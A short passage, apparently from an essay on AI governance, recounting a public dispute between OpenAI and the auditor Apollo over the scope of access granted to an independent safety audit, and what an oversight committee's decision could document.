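By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing publicly about whether OpenAI was doing what it had announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

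If Apollo is right, this is the kind of decoupling Westphal and Zajac described, but outsiders heard about it within weeks because Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss the limits of its work. If Apollo can appeal to the SSC as Transluce can, the committee could decide how much access to the training OpenAI has to give. A published decision against management would document the kind of refusal that outsiders now have to piece together from court testimony.
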